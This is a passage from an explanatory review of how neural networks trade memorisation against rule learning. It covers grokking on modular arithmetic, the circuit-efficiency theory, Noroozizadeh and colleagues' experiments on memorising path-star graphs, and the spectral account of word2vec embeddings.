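However, the network had enough space to memorise the full table instead of finding the rule. A transformer of this shape has about 226,000 weights. At the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured for facts, it could store the table five times over. The network did memorise the training sums before it learned to add.

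*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same periodic features in an image-generating network that learned to add numbers shown as pictures. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that networks use circles for multiplication too, although the choice of transform can hide them. The embeddings for multiplication had seemed to use all frequencies at once. But every non-zero number modulo 113 is a power of 3, and multiplying two powers adds their exponents. When the researchers ordered the numbers by exponent, only a few frequencies remained, and the network turned out to be adding the exponents on circles.

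### The cost of memorising

Regularisation can lead a network to replace a table that already works with a rule. Nanda and colleagues tracked the table and the circles separately during training by removing either the five frequencies or everything else. For the first 1,400 passes, the network only memorised. Over the next 8,000, it gradually came to use the circles for the training sums, while accuracy on the unseen sums hardly changed. That accuracy then rose suddenly as weight decay removed what was left of the memorised answers. Without weight decay or some other regularisation, their networks never showed this sudden improvement.

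Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, turned this into a theory. With weight decay, training minimises

cross-entropy loss + (α/2) × (the sum of all squared weights)

where α sets the strength of the decay. Once all the training answers are right, a network can still reduce the cross-entropy by making its logits larger, but this usually takes larger weights. A mechanism is efficient if it produces large logits from small weights. Given a memorising mechanism and a rule that both fit the data, training gradually shifts weight to the more efficient one. Grokking occurs when the rule is more efficient but slower to learn.

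Memorising becomes less efficient as the training set grows. Adding an example that the network already predicts correctly changes nothing, but fitting one that it gets wrong takes more weight. A network that has learned the rule therefore needs no more weight for ten thousand examples than for a thousand, while one that memorises needs more for almost every new example. For a handful of examples, memorising should take less weight than the rule, so there must be a critical dataset size at which both take the same amount.

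To measure how large a network's weights must be when it only memorises, Varma and colleagues trained networks on sums with random answers. The weight size needed for a given logit grew with the number of examples, but not in networks that had learned the circles. The researchers also predicted that a network would lose the rule if training continued on too few examples, an effect they call ungrokking. They took networks that could add perfectly and trained them further on small subsets of the same sums. Below a certain subset size, accuracy on the remaining sums fell to near zero, even though the networks had seen no new data and no wrong answers. The strength of the weight decay did not change this threshold, as the theory predicts.

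The evidence for the theory is unusually good because the theory predicted such an odd result in advance. The theory's main weakness is that other researchers have seen grokking without weight decay. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent has an implicit bias with a similar effect, but they did not test this. They also measure efficiency by the size of the weights rather than the number of weights or bits, so a mechanism could be efficient in their sense without being compact.

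### Rules and facts in one network

Language models have to learn rules, such as the one that turns "jump" into "jumped", and also memorise facts, such as that "go" becomes "went". Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, studied this combination in a model simple enough to solve mathematically. Each input is a list of d random numbers and has a label of +1 or −1. For most inputs, a rule sets the label according to which side of a fixed dividing plane the input falls on. For the remaining fraction ε, which are the facts, a coin flip decides the label. The training data does not mark which inputs are facts. The learner has to reproduce the facts' labels and apply the rule to new inputs.

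A learner that can only draw one dividing plane cannot do both. If it finds the rule exactly, it gets half the facts wrong, and if it shifts the plane to suit the facts, it gets worse at the rule. More flexible learners can manage both. Farné and colleagues analysed kernel methods, which label an input by comparing it with every training input. The comparison depends on the overlap ρ between the two, and for this problem it is equivalent to

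K(ρ) = μ₁²ρ + μ⋆²ρ²

The linear part learns the rule, and the squared part acts as a lookup table that can correct the label when a training input appears again. As in an MLP layer, squaring makes accidental overlaps negligible, so the squared part has almost no effect on other inputs.

The balance between a kernel's linear and squared parts determines how well it can both apply the rule and recall the facts. With hardly any regularisation, every kernel that has a squared part recalls all the facts. If the linear part is too strong, the learner needs more regularisation to apply the rule as well as it can, which makes it forget some facts. If the linear part is too weak, the learner keeps the facts but applies the rule less well. With squared error, a common measure, one exact balance allows both perfect recall and the best rule learning. With 10% facts, the two parts are almost equal at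 that balance. In one case that Farné and colleagues worked out, the error on new inputs was 20.8%, against 20.1% for the best possible method. With hinge loss, another common measure, perfect recall and the best rule learning nearly coincide, but not exactly.

Spare capacity helps with both recalling facts and learning the rule. In versions of the learner with a limited number of weights, perfect recall was possible only above a certain size, and the trade-off between recall and the rule became milder as the size grew. The extra capacity let the learner store the facts alongside the rule, but nothing pushed it to store them in a more structured form.

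Farné and colleagues then built a similar task from CIFAR10. They labelled cats +1 and dogs −1, and gave each car a random label. Of the 6,144 training images, 1,228 were cars. They trained image networks without explicit regularisation, froze everything except the last layer, and refitted that layer with varying amounts of regularisation. When the frozen layers were random and untrained, the amount of regularisation that worked best for telling new cats from dogs left a substantial fraction of the cars with the wrong label. With a trained four-layer network, the best amount still gave every car its assigned label. Training had produced internal vectors from which a single linear layer could recover both the cat–dog rule and the car labels.

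This is encouraging, but the task is easier than the one in the mathematical model in one respect. All the facts are about cars and none of the rule's examples are, so a network can tell the two apart by recognising cars. In the mathematical model, nothing about an input reveals whether its label follows the rule. The experiment also cannot show how the network stored the cars' labels, because a linear layer could read them from either a lookup table or a geometric structure.

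### Weight decay, optimisers and timing

Recent experiments with transformers show that the outcome also depends on details of the training method. Ali (2026), in *Critical Windows of Complexity Control*, trained a two-layer transformer to apply two operations in a row, each chosen from eight random reshufflings of 16 symbols. The training data contained 45 of the 64 possible pairs of operations, and the test used the other 19. A network can pass the test by learning the eight operations and chaining them, but not by memorising the result for each training pair.

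Ali switched weight decay on for different parts of a 20,000-step run. The three shorter periods and the full run all had the same total decay.

| Steps with weight decay | Accuracy on unseen pairs |
|---|---|
| None | 0.15 |
| 0 to 5,000 | 0.15 |
| 5,000 to 10,000 | 0.93 |
| 15,000 to 20,000 | 0.74 |
| All | 0.91 |

Early weight decay had no effect, perhaps because the network had not yet memorised anything for it to remove. Ali concludes that a narrow window in training determines whether the network memorises or reasons. The window has a sharp start, but the results count against a sharp end, since the network still got most of the unseen pairs right when weight decay was applied only in the last 5,000 steps. Each average comes from only three runs, and the effect did not appear in modular arithmetic, where constant weight decay worked better.

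In *For Better or for Worse, Transformers Seek Patterns for Memorization*, Panwar, Weiss and colleagues (2025) trained language models on mixtures of datasets for several passes. The models memorised each dataset in a distinct burst, and the order was consistent. When a dataset had weak patterns or none, larger models sometimes memorised it later than smaller ones. This fits the view that networks search for patterns before memorising, and it suggests that extra capacity can prolong the search.

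The bias towards simple patterns also depends partly on the optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into changes in the weights, and a different optimiser can weaken it. The optimiser Muon, for example, resets all the singular values of each update to 1. In the grid with the missing number, this would remove the strong pattern's head start, which was the reason for the low-rank answer. *Muon Learns Facts Better* cites work by Dragutinović and colleagues (2026) in which Muon's more even learning made it harder for networks to discover structure that several tasks shared.

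Nichani and colleagues found that plain gradient descent learns to use the relation before the subject, so learning both at similar rates is an advantage for factual recall. *Muon Learns Facts Better* proves that, with S subjects and R relations, gradient descent takes about √(S/R) times as long to learn the subject as the relation, up to logarithmic factors. For 64 subjects and 16 relations, the ratio is about 2. Under Muon, it is close to 1. With Adam, another widely used optimiser, the order depends on the particular embeddings and can reverse.

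The researchers tested this on a small language model and 49,152 facts about fictional people. The model learned to tell the people apart much earlier with Muon than with plain gradient descent, but after 30,000 steps its accuracy was similar with all the optimisers. The theory assumes frozen embeddings, so it cannot show whether Muon would also lead to a different geometry.

### Savings need redundancy

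The circles save space because one rule determines every entry in the addition table. Atomic facts don't follow from a rule in this way, so they resemble the random answers on which Varma and colleagues trained networks. Those networks needed larger weights to memorise more examples.

Efficiency favours a rule over memorised examples because the rule already predicts the next example. But no arrangement of people in a ring predicts where a newcomer will sit. A lookup table needs new entries for the newcomer, and a geometric store that places people on a circle needs a new position, so both grow with the data. Efficiency therefore gives no reason to expect one rather than the other.

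In Ali's task, all 720 training examples follow from 128 associations, one for each combination of eight operations and 16 symbols. A network that learns to chain operations no longer has to memorise the 720 results, but it still has to store the operations, which are random. It could store them as compact geometric structure or as memorised associations.

The low-rank bias has a similar problem. A grid with countries as rows and capitals as columns has a single 1 in each row and column, so all its singular values are equal and no pattern is stronger than the others. The grid for the ring of six has singular values of 1 and 2, so a bias towards strong patterns could shape the embeddings there, even though it would save no space. An explanation based on saving space cannot account for the global geometry that networks develop when trained to memorise graphs.

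## Networks trained to memorise graphs

When a network memorises a graph, the experimenter knows every link in the training data and every distance between points that never appeared together, so it is easy to check whether the embeddings reflect those distances. In a paper released in October 2025 and published at the ICML conference in 2026, Noroozizadeh and colleagues chose a graph on which a lookup memory ought to fail, because their networks had to memorise the links and then answer a question that a lookup could answer only through a long chain of steps.

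### A graph with one hard decision

In a path-star graph, separate paths of equal length lead out from one central node, the root. An example is a railway with 10,000 lines that leave a single hub and never meet again, each with five stations beyond the hub. A traveller going from the hub to a particular terminus (a leaf of the graph) only has to choose the first station, because the lines don't branch after that.

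Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) designed this graph to defeat networks that learn by predicting the next token. Their prompts listed the links of a small new graph in random order and named the root and a leaf, and the network had to write out the path between them. The path is easy to find by tracing back from the leaf, because every node after the root has only one predecessor. But the networks picked the first node after the root at random. During training, a network is given the correct path up to the token it has to predict, so it soon learns to look up the previous node in the list of links and copy the node that follows it. This works for every node except the first, and once the network has learned it, the later nodes no longer help it learn to choose the first.

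Noroozizadeh and colleagues moved the graph from the prompt into the weights. They used one very large graph throughout and trained on two kinds of example. An edge-memorisation example consists of two tokens, a node and one of its neighbours. A path-finding example consists of a leaf followed by the whole path from the root to that leaf. A few pause tokens separate the leaf from the path. These are dummy tokens that give the network extra computation and speed up training. The path-finding examples covered 75% of the leaves, and the test used the rest. The network had therefore seen every link on the test paths, but never two of them joined together. Test paths share only the root with training paths.

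### Why a lookup should get stuck

Suppose a path runs from the root through A, B, C and D to the leaf E. Given E, the network must output A, the first node after the root. Using lookups, it has to go from E to D, D to C, C to B and B to A, which takes four lookups in sequence. A path of ten nodes, including the root, takes eight.

A transformer with 12 layers might have room for such a chain, but it would be hard to find by gradient descent. When the codes are arbitrary, C's code resembles A's no more than it resembles any other node's. A network that has learned half the chain therefore answers no better than one that has learned none of it, and the loss barely changes until the network has learned the whole chain. The number of possible chains grows exponentially with their length. Ten candidate operations at each of eight steps would give 100 million chains, and the gradient would barely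 indicate which one works.

Training data that rewards partial progress can remove this obstacle. Khona, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Understanding of Stepwise Inference in Transformers*, trained small transformers to find paths through graphs whose links run one way. The networks learned to join pieces of paths from the training data. They did better when they could write out the intermediate nodes than when they had to judge at once whether a path existed, and this difference was largest when the training paths were short.

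Noroozizadeh and colleagues point out that these graphs had only about 200 nodes and that the training and test paths overlapped. The paths also varied in length, so the short ones could prepare the network for the long ones. In the path-star graph, all paths have the same length and none overlap. In the strictest version of the task, the researchers trained the network on only the first node of each path, so later nodes could not guide it.

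The claim that a lookup would fail here is informal. Existing theorems mostly show that some function in a large family is hard to learn, not how hard this particular chain is. The most direct evidence is a control experiment in which the same transformer, with its embeddings frozen, failed to find paths even after 50,000 passes through the data, whereas networks with trainable embeddings improved within a couple of thousand.

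For a graph of 50,000 nodes, freezing the embeddings also reduces the number of trainable weights by about 19 million, nearly half the total. But a lack of storage capacity is unlikely to explain the failure. The links in both directions amount to about 1.6 million bits, and the remaining 21 million weights could hold more than 25 times that much at the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured.

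### Unseen paths

Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained a transformer and a Mamba model, which carries a running summary of the text forward instead of using attention. With trainable embeddings, both models predicted unseen paths with up to 100% accuracy on path-star graphs of up to 50,000 nodes, with paths of length 6 to 10. Accuracy was lower on some graphs but always far above chance. On a graph with 10,000 paths, a random guess at the first node is right once in 10,000 tries.

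Accuracy also reached 100% when the researchers trained the networks on the first node alone, so the networks did not need training on the later nodes to learn the first. Consistent with this, networks trained on the full task learned the nodes in no particular order. If they had learned to work backwards from the leaf, they would have mastered the node next to the leaf first and the node next to the root last.

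The models needed to memorise each link in both directions. A transformer that had seen only the outward links, from each node to the next one along its path, did poorly at writing paths in either direction. One that had seen only the inward links could retrace a path from leaf to root but could not write it from root to leaf. Language models show a similar weakness, known as the reversal curse. After training on "A is B", they often fail to answer that B is A. The researchers do not know whether one-way training damages the geometry or only the network's ability to use it. The need for both directions is a restriction because ordinary text often states a fact in only one.

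They also tried a harder graph, the tree-star, in which every node after the root branches in two, so the network has to choose at each step. The transformer again did better than chance on unseen paths. The task was much harder when the test paths lay in entirely separate branches from the training paths than when the two sets shared their first few nodes.

The embeddings suggest how the networks avoided the chain of lookups. Noroozizadeh and colleagues measured the cosine similarity (the dot product after rescaling both vectors to length 1) between the embeddings of each leaf and every first node. Leaves were more similar to the first node of their own path than to those of other paths. This held even on the test paths, where the leaf and the first node had never appeared in the same example.

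If all the nodes on a path share a direction in this way, finding the first node takes one comparison instead of eight lookups. The shared direction can be weak. In 384 dimensions, the width of most of these transformers, the cosine between two random vectors typically has a magnitude of about 0.05, and the largest of 10,000 random cosines is about 0.22. A cosine clearly above 0.22 between a leaf and its own first node is therefore enough to distinguish that node from all the others.

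This is global structure, since no single link shows which leaf belongs with which first node, but it is coarser than the circle for the ring of six. The comparison shows that the embeddings reflect which path a node is on, but it doesn't test whether they also reflect how far along the path it is. Embeddings showed finer detail on much smaller graphs. In a transformer trained on a ring of 15 nodes, the similarity between two nodes' embeddings fell gradually with their distance around the ring, all the way to the opposite side.

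### Training on links alone

The path-finding examples are an obvious possible cause of the geometry. Embeddings that show which nodes belong together help a network find paths, so training on the task might have produced them.

Noroozizadeh and colleagues removed the path-finding examples and trained on links only. Leaves were still most similar to the first nodes of their own paths, and the pattern was much clearer in Mamba than in the transformer. Models trained only on links also developed geometry for the small graphs, which were a ring of 15 nodes, a four-by-four grid, a path-star with four short paths and an irregular graph in two separate pieces.

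The researchers then took transformers that had memorised only the links of the large graphs and trained them further on path-finding. The models reached high accuracy on unseen paths, then usually lost it quickly as this second stage damaged what they had memorised. Reporting peak accuracy makes the result look better than it is, but luck can't explain high accuracy when a guess has one chance in thousands of being right. The second stage contained no information about the test paths, so the grouping of their nodes must have come from the links. The geometry can therefore form without path-finding supervision, although such supervision may still strengthen it.

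### Room for a lookup

Noroozizadeh and colleagues argue that their networks have enough room to store the large graphs as a lookup, so a lack of room would not explain why the networks arrange their embeddings. They use a theorem of Nichani and colleagues to estimate that an MLP layer of width 400 can store about 160,000 associations, enough for 50,000 links in both directions. But the theorem holds only up to logarithmic factors, which can be large. The estimate from bits per parameter is better support for the same conclusion.

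The cleanest test on small graphs used a network with an embedding layer, one trainable matrix and an output layer that reused the embeddings, with no attention or nonlinear steps. When the embeddings were frozen, the network could store links only as a lookup in the matrix, and it fitted all of them perfectly. When the embeddings were trainable and everything else was unchanged, it developed a geometry instead. The embeddings had 512 dimensions and the graphs had about 15 nodes, so every node could have had an embedding perpendicular to all the others.

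Two common training techniques might still have discouraged a lookup: weight decay and dropout, which switches off a random part of the network at each training step. The researchers turned both off for the ring of 15 and still found a geometry. To check that it encoded the links, they altered the middle matrix so that it could strengthen, weaken or flip the main directions of the embeddings but not mix them. The smallest gap between a neighbour's score and a non-neighbour's was then 7.87, so the embeddings, with a single weight for each direction, were enough to reproduce every link.

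However, the result depended on how training began. The embeddings in that experiment started with random entries of typical size 0.02, as is standard for GPT models. When the entries started at a typical size of 1, with a low learning rate (meaning small training steps) and neither weight decay nor dropout, the network learned a pure lookup. Its embeddings stayed nearly perpendicular and the same gap was −0.75. With this larger start, the researchers could restore the geometry by raising the learning rate, by adding strong weight decay, or by adding dropout together with a somewhat higher learning rate.

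The size of the starting embeddings probably matters because the same change to the weights rotates a small embedding far more than a large one. In 512 dimensions, the larger embeddings start with a length of about 23 and the smaller ones with a length of about 0.45. Small starting weights also led gradient descent to favour the strong pattern in the grid with a missing number. The experiment therefore shows that geometry can arise without weight decay, dropout or a narrow embedding layer, although the small starting embeddings may themselves be a pressure from the training set-up.

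### Two steps against a hundred

A third possibility is that gradient descent finds the geometry first and never reaches a lookup table. Arpit and colleagues showed that networks trained to classify images learn patterns before they memorise exceptions.

Networks trained to memorise graphs learned the lookup before the geometry. With frozen embeddings of 512 dimensions, the simple network memorised every small graph in two steps of gradient descent, consistent with the one-step result of Nichani and colleagues. With trainable embeddings, a visible geometry took about 100 steps to appear on the small path-star graph. Noroozizadeh and colleagues attribute the difference from image classifiers to the fact that token embeddings, unlike photographs, start out nearly perpendicular to one another, as a lookup requires.

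The contrast is less stark than it looks from these numbers. The lookup took two steps at a learning rate of 0.1, at which the geometry did not form. The geometry took about 200 steps in further runs at rates of 0.01 and 0.001, so the comparison is between large steps and small ones. The lookup was also this fast only in a very wide network. With 32 dimensions, it still fitted the path-star and the grid, but took roughly 500 steps at a rate of 0.01. Two-step memorisation is even less likely for the large graphs, which had 50,000 nodes in 384 dimensions.

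The basic point holds despite these objections, because the wide networks could reach a lookup almost immediately but still ended up with a geometry. Noroozizadeh and colleagues suggest that this is a minimal case of grokking. The comparison also shows why speed alone cannot settle the question. In Nanda and colleagues' addition experiment, the circles also formed after the network had memorised the sums, and a geometry of memorised links could replace a lookup in the same way if it were more efficient.

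### No saving in space

Storing the path-star graph as a geometry takes no fewer bits than storing it as a lookup. A lookup stores the name of each node's neighbour along the path, which takes log₂ d + log₂ ℓ bits per node for d paths of length ℓ. With 10,000 paths of length 6, this is about 16 bits per node, or 32 if the network stores both directions. A geometry can give each path its own direction in space and place the nodes along it. About log d dimensions are enough to keep d directions well apart, and each coordinate needs about log₂ ℓ bits. Leaving out constant factors, the total is log₂ d × log₂ ℓ, or about 34 bits per node, which is slightly more than a two-way lookup and about twice as much as a one-way lookup.

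Gradient descent responds more directly to the size of the weights than to bits, so Noroozizadeh and colleagues also compared the sums of squared weights that a lookup and a geometry need. They required every neighbour to score at least 1 higher than every non-neighbour. A lookup then needs a sum of about one for each link in each direction, and a geometry needs at least one for each node. A ring has as many links as nodes, so the lookup's sum is at most twice the geometry's. That factor of two cannot fully explain why a geometry develops, since a small transformer still developed one when it was trained on each link in only one direction, which removes the factor.

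The geometry can also require far more than its minimum. On a long ring, neighbours and second neighbours have almost the same position on the circle, so the network needs large weights to separate their scores. The table compares the smallest sum of squared weights, including the embeddings, for a lookup over perpendicular keys and for a plain circle, both in a network with one middle matrix. The comparison ignores the circle's problem with self-answers.

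| Nodes in the ring | Lookup | Circle |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 14 | 8 |
| 15 | 36 | 37 |
| 60 | 143 | 566 |

For the 15-node ring used in training, storing the graph as a circle and storing it as memorised associations require weights of almost the same size. On longer rings, the circle requires much larger weights. A real network can use more coordinates than a plain circle does, which lets it separate neighbours with smaller weights. Even so, a simple preference for small weights would not lead it to prioritise the global pattern.

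Compactness could still favour geometry in graphs where each node has hundreds of neighbours, provided that a few coordinates can express the pattern of links. This is because the size of a lookup grows with the number of links, while the size of a geometry grows with the number of nodes. Noroozizadeh and colleagues limit their claim to sparse graphs, which have about as many links as nodes.

### The memorisation puzzle

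Noroozizadeh and colleagues write in their summary for general readers that they do not yet know why a network arrives at a geometry when a lookup fits the data, is easier to find and takes no more space. They call this open question the memorisation puzzle.

The four tests do not rule out subtler explanations. Even if a network can represent a lookup, training may be more likely to produce the geometry, perhaps because the geometry is flatter. A solution is flat if small changes to the weights hardly raise the loss, and the noise in ordinary training tends to push networks out of solutions that are not flat. A geometry could be flatter than a lookup even if both need the same number of bits and equally large weights. Noroozizadeh and colleagues mention flatness as a possible explanation but do not test it. They also mention that weight decay, dropout and high learning rates can all push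 networks towards solutions with fewer independent directions. All three made the geometry on the ring stronger.

The tests also used different networks. The networks that solved the difficult path-finding task had far fewer dimensions than nodes and were trained with weight decay. The networks without these conditions memorised graphs of about 15 nodes and were not given a path-finding task. A general tendency may produce geometry in the small networks, and a shortage of dimensions may make it much stronger in the large ones. Repeating the large experiment without weight decay and with more dimensions than nodes would help separate the two effects, but 50,000 nodes would need an embedding table of at least 2.5 billion weights. A path-star with a few hundred nodes would be more practical.

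### Structure in cramped networks

An earlier study, *Do LLMs dream of elephants (when told not to)?* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024), ties structured embeddings to this shortage of dimensions. Each token had a hidden list of yes-or-no properties, with one token for every combination, so eight properties give 256 tokens. The network saw a set of tokens, most of which shared many properties with a missing token, and had to name the missing one.

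A one-layer transformer could solve this task with frozen random embeddings when the embeddings had more dimensions than there were tokens. With fewer dimensions, it needed to train the embeddings to reach good accuracy. The trained embeddings reflected the hidden properties, and the dot product of two tokens fell roughly linearly with the number of properties on which they differed. Jiang and colleagues concluded that perpendicular embeddings and a lookup matrix adequately describe wide networks, and that structure becomes important in narrow ones.

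Noroozizadeh and colleagues reject this division because their networks developed a geometry with 512 dimensions for about 15 nodes. But the two results conflict less than they appear to. Jiang and colleagues froze the embeddings and showed that a wide network can do without structured ones, while Noroozizadeh and colleagues tested whether structured embeddings form when the network is free to train them. Both groups found that a wide network can fit the data with frozen embeddings.

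The tasks also differ in how redundant their data is. In the data of Jiang and colleagues, eight hidden properties determine which of the 256 tokens tend to appear together. A narrow network can save space by learning these properties, much as the addition network saved space by using circles. A network that stores the links of a path-star graph cannot save space this way.

Jiang and colleagues also found that structured embeddings and a lookup table can work together. In trained transformers, they replaced the matrix that acts on the output of attention with a hand-built sum of outer products, and accuracy fell only slightly. They proved that a matrix of this kind can also solve the task when the embeddings have the straight-line structure. A network with structured embeddings may therefore still use its weight matrices as a lookup table.

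### Filling in missing entries

A different explanation is based on the way networks multiply matrices. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, trained a one-layer attention network on 80 people, each of whom lived in one of 20 cities and spoke the language that went with it. The network learned everyone's city but the language of only one person in each city, and was then tested on the languages of the other three.

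Huang and colleagues compared two versions of the network that differed in the attention layer's value and output matrices, which together determine what information the layer passes on. One version trained the two matrices separately, and the other trained a single matrix in place of their product. The two versions can represent exactly the same functions, and both fitted the training data perfectly. Only the network with separate matrices gave the right languages in the test. The other had memorised its examples and treated all the languages as equally likely for everybody else.

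Huang and colleagues varied only the output and value matrices in this experiment. They merged the key and query matrices, which determine how much attention each token receives, in both versions. Noroozizadeh and colleagues mistakenly describe the experiment as a comparison between separate and merged key and query matrices. The distinction matters because the value matrix acts directly on the codes of the people. Those codes were fixed and perpendicular, so a trainable value matrix had much the same effect as a trainable embedding.

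Huang and colleagues prove that, with attention held fixed, training a single merged matrix leads towards the solution with the smallest sum of squared entries. In the earlier example of a grid with rows (2, 2) and (1, ?), this would put a 0 in the empty cell, because any other number adds to the sum. Training two separate matrices leads towards a small nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values. The grid's nuclear norm is 3.61 with a 0 in the empty cell and reaches its minimum, 3.16, with a 1. Training separate matrices would therefore fill the cell with 1, the number that continues the pattern.

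In the task with cities and languages, the same preference fills in the missing languages, whether or not the connection makes sense. Huang and colleagues also fine-tuned five language models on made-up pairings, such as a person's sport and favourite music, and the models readily extended these to new people after a few examples.

Noroozizadeh and colleagues reply that an explanation based on completing missing entries does not apply to a memorised graph, because the training data specify whether each pair of nodes is linked. This is a strong objection to the simplest version of the explanation, but they concede that it is not conclusive. The training data fix which pairs are linked but leave the network's scores partly free, because many different sets of scores rank the neighbours highest. A preference for a small nuclear norm could still determine which of these sets the network learns.

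At least for the ring of six, a preference for a low nuclear norm would not lead to the circle. If each neighbour must outscore everyone else, including the person who is asking, by at least 1, the scores with the smallest nuclear norm are the lookup's scores with 1/3 subtracted from each. People two and three seats away therefore still get the same score. This small case suggests that a low nuclear norm alone is a poor explanation for scores that fall with distance. The preference could still affect the embeddings, since a network can produce local scores from embeddings that also hold global information.

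### From symbols to language

All of the path-finding results come from artificial symbols, with every node a single token and every link in the same two-token format. In ordinary text, a name often spans several tokens and a writer can express the same relation in dozens of ways, so a language model has to identify which entities a sentence connects before it can place them geometrically. Noroozizadeh and colleagues consider the step to natural language far from straightforward. Ravfogel and colleagues, who adopted the geometric account in their later theory of attribute superposition, also began with artificial data.

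The large experiments also used a narrow range of graphs. All were path-stars or tree-stars, which have no loops and only one route to each leaf. A network can find the start of a path in such a graph by recognising which branch a leaf belongs to, whereas the geometry would have to do much more for a graph with many crossing routes. The links also have to appear in the right form in the training data. Noroozizadeh and colleagues cite a study by Wang and colleagues (2024) in which networks trained on graphs with fewer than 500 nodes could produce only paths, or pieces of paths, that had appeared in training. They suspect that those networks failed because they were trained on whole paths and never on the separate links.

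The researchers trained 12-layer transformers from scratch and did not examine how size or pretraining on large amounts of text would change the result. A larger network has more capacity to store associations in a lookup table, but the experiments with wide networks suggest that extra capacity alone would not stop a geometry from forming.

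## Where the geometry comes from in the simplest models

A network trained only on links can learn embeddings that also reflect longer distances. The extra information comes from the leading eigenvectors of the matrix of links. Mathematical analysis of very simple networks shows how training singles out these eigenvectors.

### Patterns on a railway line

If we leave out the hub for now, one line of the hub railway has five stations. Its adjacency matrix A is a grid like the seating grid for the ring of six, with a 1 wherever two stations are neighbours. If we give each station a number, multiplying the list of numbers by A replaces each station's number with the sum of its neighbours' numbers. An eigenvector is a list that this multiplication only scales, which is not true of most lists, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. For example, multiplying the list 1, 1, 0, −1, −1 by A leaves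 it unchanged, so its eigenvalue is 1.

The line has five such patterns.

| Pattern | Numbers at stations 1 to 5 | Eigenvalue | Eigenvalue with self-links | The same after ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hump | 1, 1.73, 2, 1.73, 1 | 1.73 | 2.73 | 23,000 |
| Tilt | 1, 1, 0, −1, −1 | 1 | 2 | 1,024 |
| Dip | 1, 0, −1, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Broken zigzag | 1, −1, 0, 1, −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Zigzag | 1, −1.73, 2, −1.73, 1 | −1.73 | −0.73 | 0.04 |

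The matrix Aˡ, the product of l copies of A, counts the routes of exactly l steps between any two stations. It has the same eigenvectors as A, with each eigenvalue raised to the power l. After ten steps, the hump's eigenvalue has grown to 243, while the tilt's is still 1. The zigzag's has also grown to 243, but only because an even number of steps can never end at a neighbouring station. If the traveller may also wait at a station, each station is linked to itself, so every eigenvalue of A rises by 1 and the zigzag's contribution shrinks towards zero as l grows. The counts for long journeys then depend almost entirely on the hump and the tilt.

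Noroozizadeh and colleagues attribute the global information to the leading patterns in A. These patterns come to dominate Aˡ as l grows, so embeddings aligned with them carry information about distant nodes.

On the whole railway, each of the five patterns comes in versions that have the pattern on one line, its negative on another and a 0 at the hub. Six more patterns are the same on every line, so they don't distinguish one line from another. Embeddings built from the humps give each line its own direction, with all five of its stations along it. The embedding of the terminus therefore points the same way as that of the first station, which is what made path-finding easy.

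The tilt works against this because its numbers at the first station and the terminus have opposite signs. The two stations have a positive dot product only if the hump has more than three times the tilt's weight, but its eigenvalue is only 1.73 times as large. A network that used all five patterns in proportion to their eigenvalues would reproduce A, where the first station and the terminus score 0. Global information therefore appears in the scores only if training gives the leading patterns more than their proportional weight, a tendency called spectral bias.

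### Word embeddings as a factorised table

Much of the theory of spectral bias comes from work on word embeddings. The program word2vec, from 2013, gives each word one vector for its own occurrences and another for when it is the context of other words. It is trained to distinguish real pairs of words in a text from random pairs, using only the dot product of one word's first vector and the other word's context vector.

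Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out the best dot product for each pair. Suppose two words occur together 20 times in a text, where chance alone would give 2. If training uses k random pairs for every real one, it contains 20 real examples of this pair and about 2k random ones, so the odds that an example is real are 20 to 2k. Word2vec computes these odds as e to the power of the dot product, so the best dot product is

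ln(20/2k) = ln(20/2) − ln k

The term ln(20/2) is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the two words, which is the logarithm of how many times more often they occur together than chance predicts. Word2vec thus implicitly factorises a table of PMI values, shifted by a constant, into two sets of vectors.

With enough dimensions, every dot product can match its target, and the scores then contain only the statistics of word pairs. In practice, models use a few hundred dimensions for tens of thousands of words, so the dot products can only approximate their targets. Levy and Goldberg's theorem does not determine which approximation training will produce.

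*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2019) suggested an answer using a different kind of network. It studied networks with two weight matrices and no nonlinear step, trained to map items to their properties, and solved the whole course of training exactly for squared error, perpendicular inputs and small starting weights. The network learns each pattern in the table of items and properties separately, strongest first, for the same reason as in the grid with a missing number. If the hidden layer is too narrow for all the patterns, the network learns only the strongest.

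The order in which a network learns patterns depends on the set-up, however. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* (2026) points out that in a network with a single matrix, a pattern's strength has no effect on how fast the network learns it. In *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025), a suitably weighted squared error made a two-layer model learn all the patterns at once.

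### Which patterns word embeddings keep

Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, joined the two lines of work. They replaced word2vec's loss with a polynomial that closely matches it when the dot products are small, gave each word one vector instead of two, and weighted the pairs so that errors on all of them count equally. Training then amounts to finding embeddings whose dot products come as close as possible, in squared error, to the entries of a normalised co-occurrence matrix:

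M*ᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

Here Pᵢⱼ is how often words i and j occur together, and PᵢPⱼ is how often they would do so by chance. M* nearly equals PMI for pairs near the chance level. The two differ most for pairs that never occur together.

| Frequency relative to chance | PMI | M* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −∞ | −2 |
| 0.5 | −0.69 | −0.67 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 2.30 | 1.64 |

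The coordinates of the best d-dimensional embeddings are the d leading eigenvectors of M*, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue. Rotating all the embeddings together gives an equally good solution. The square root is needed because a dot product multiplies two embeddings together, which restores the full eigenvalue. The theorem requires the d leading eigenvalues to be non-negative. This is easy to satisfy, since M* had 4,795 non-negative eigenvalues for a vocabulary of 10,000 words and the models used 200 dimensions.

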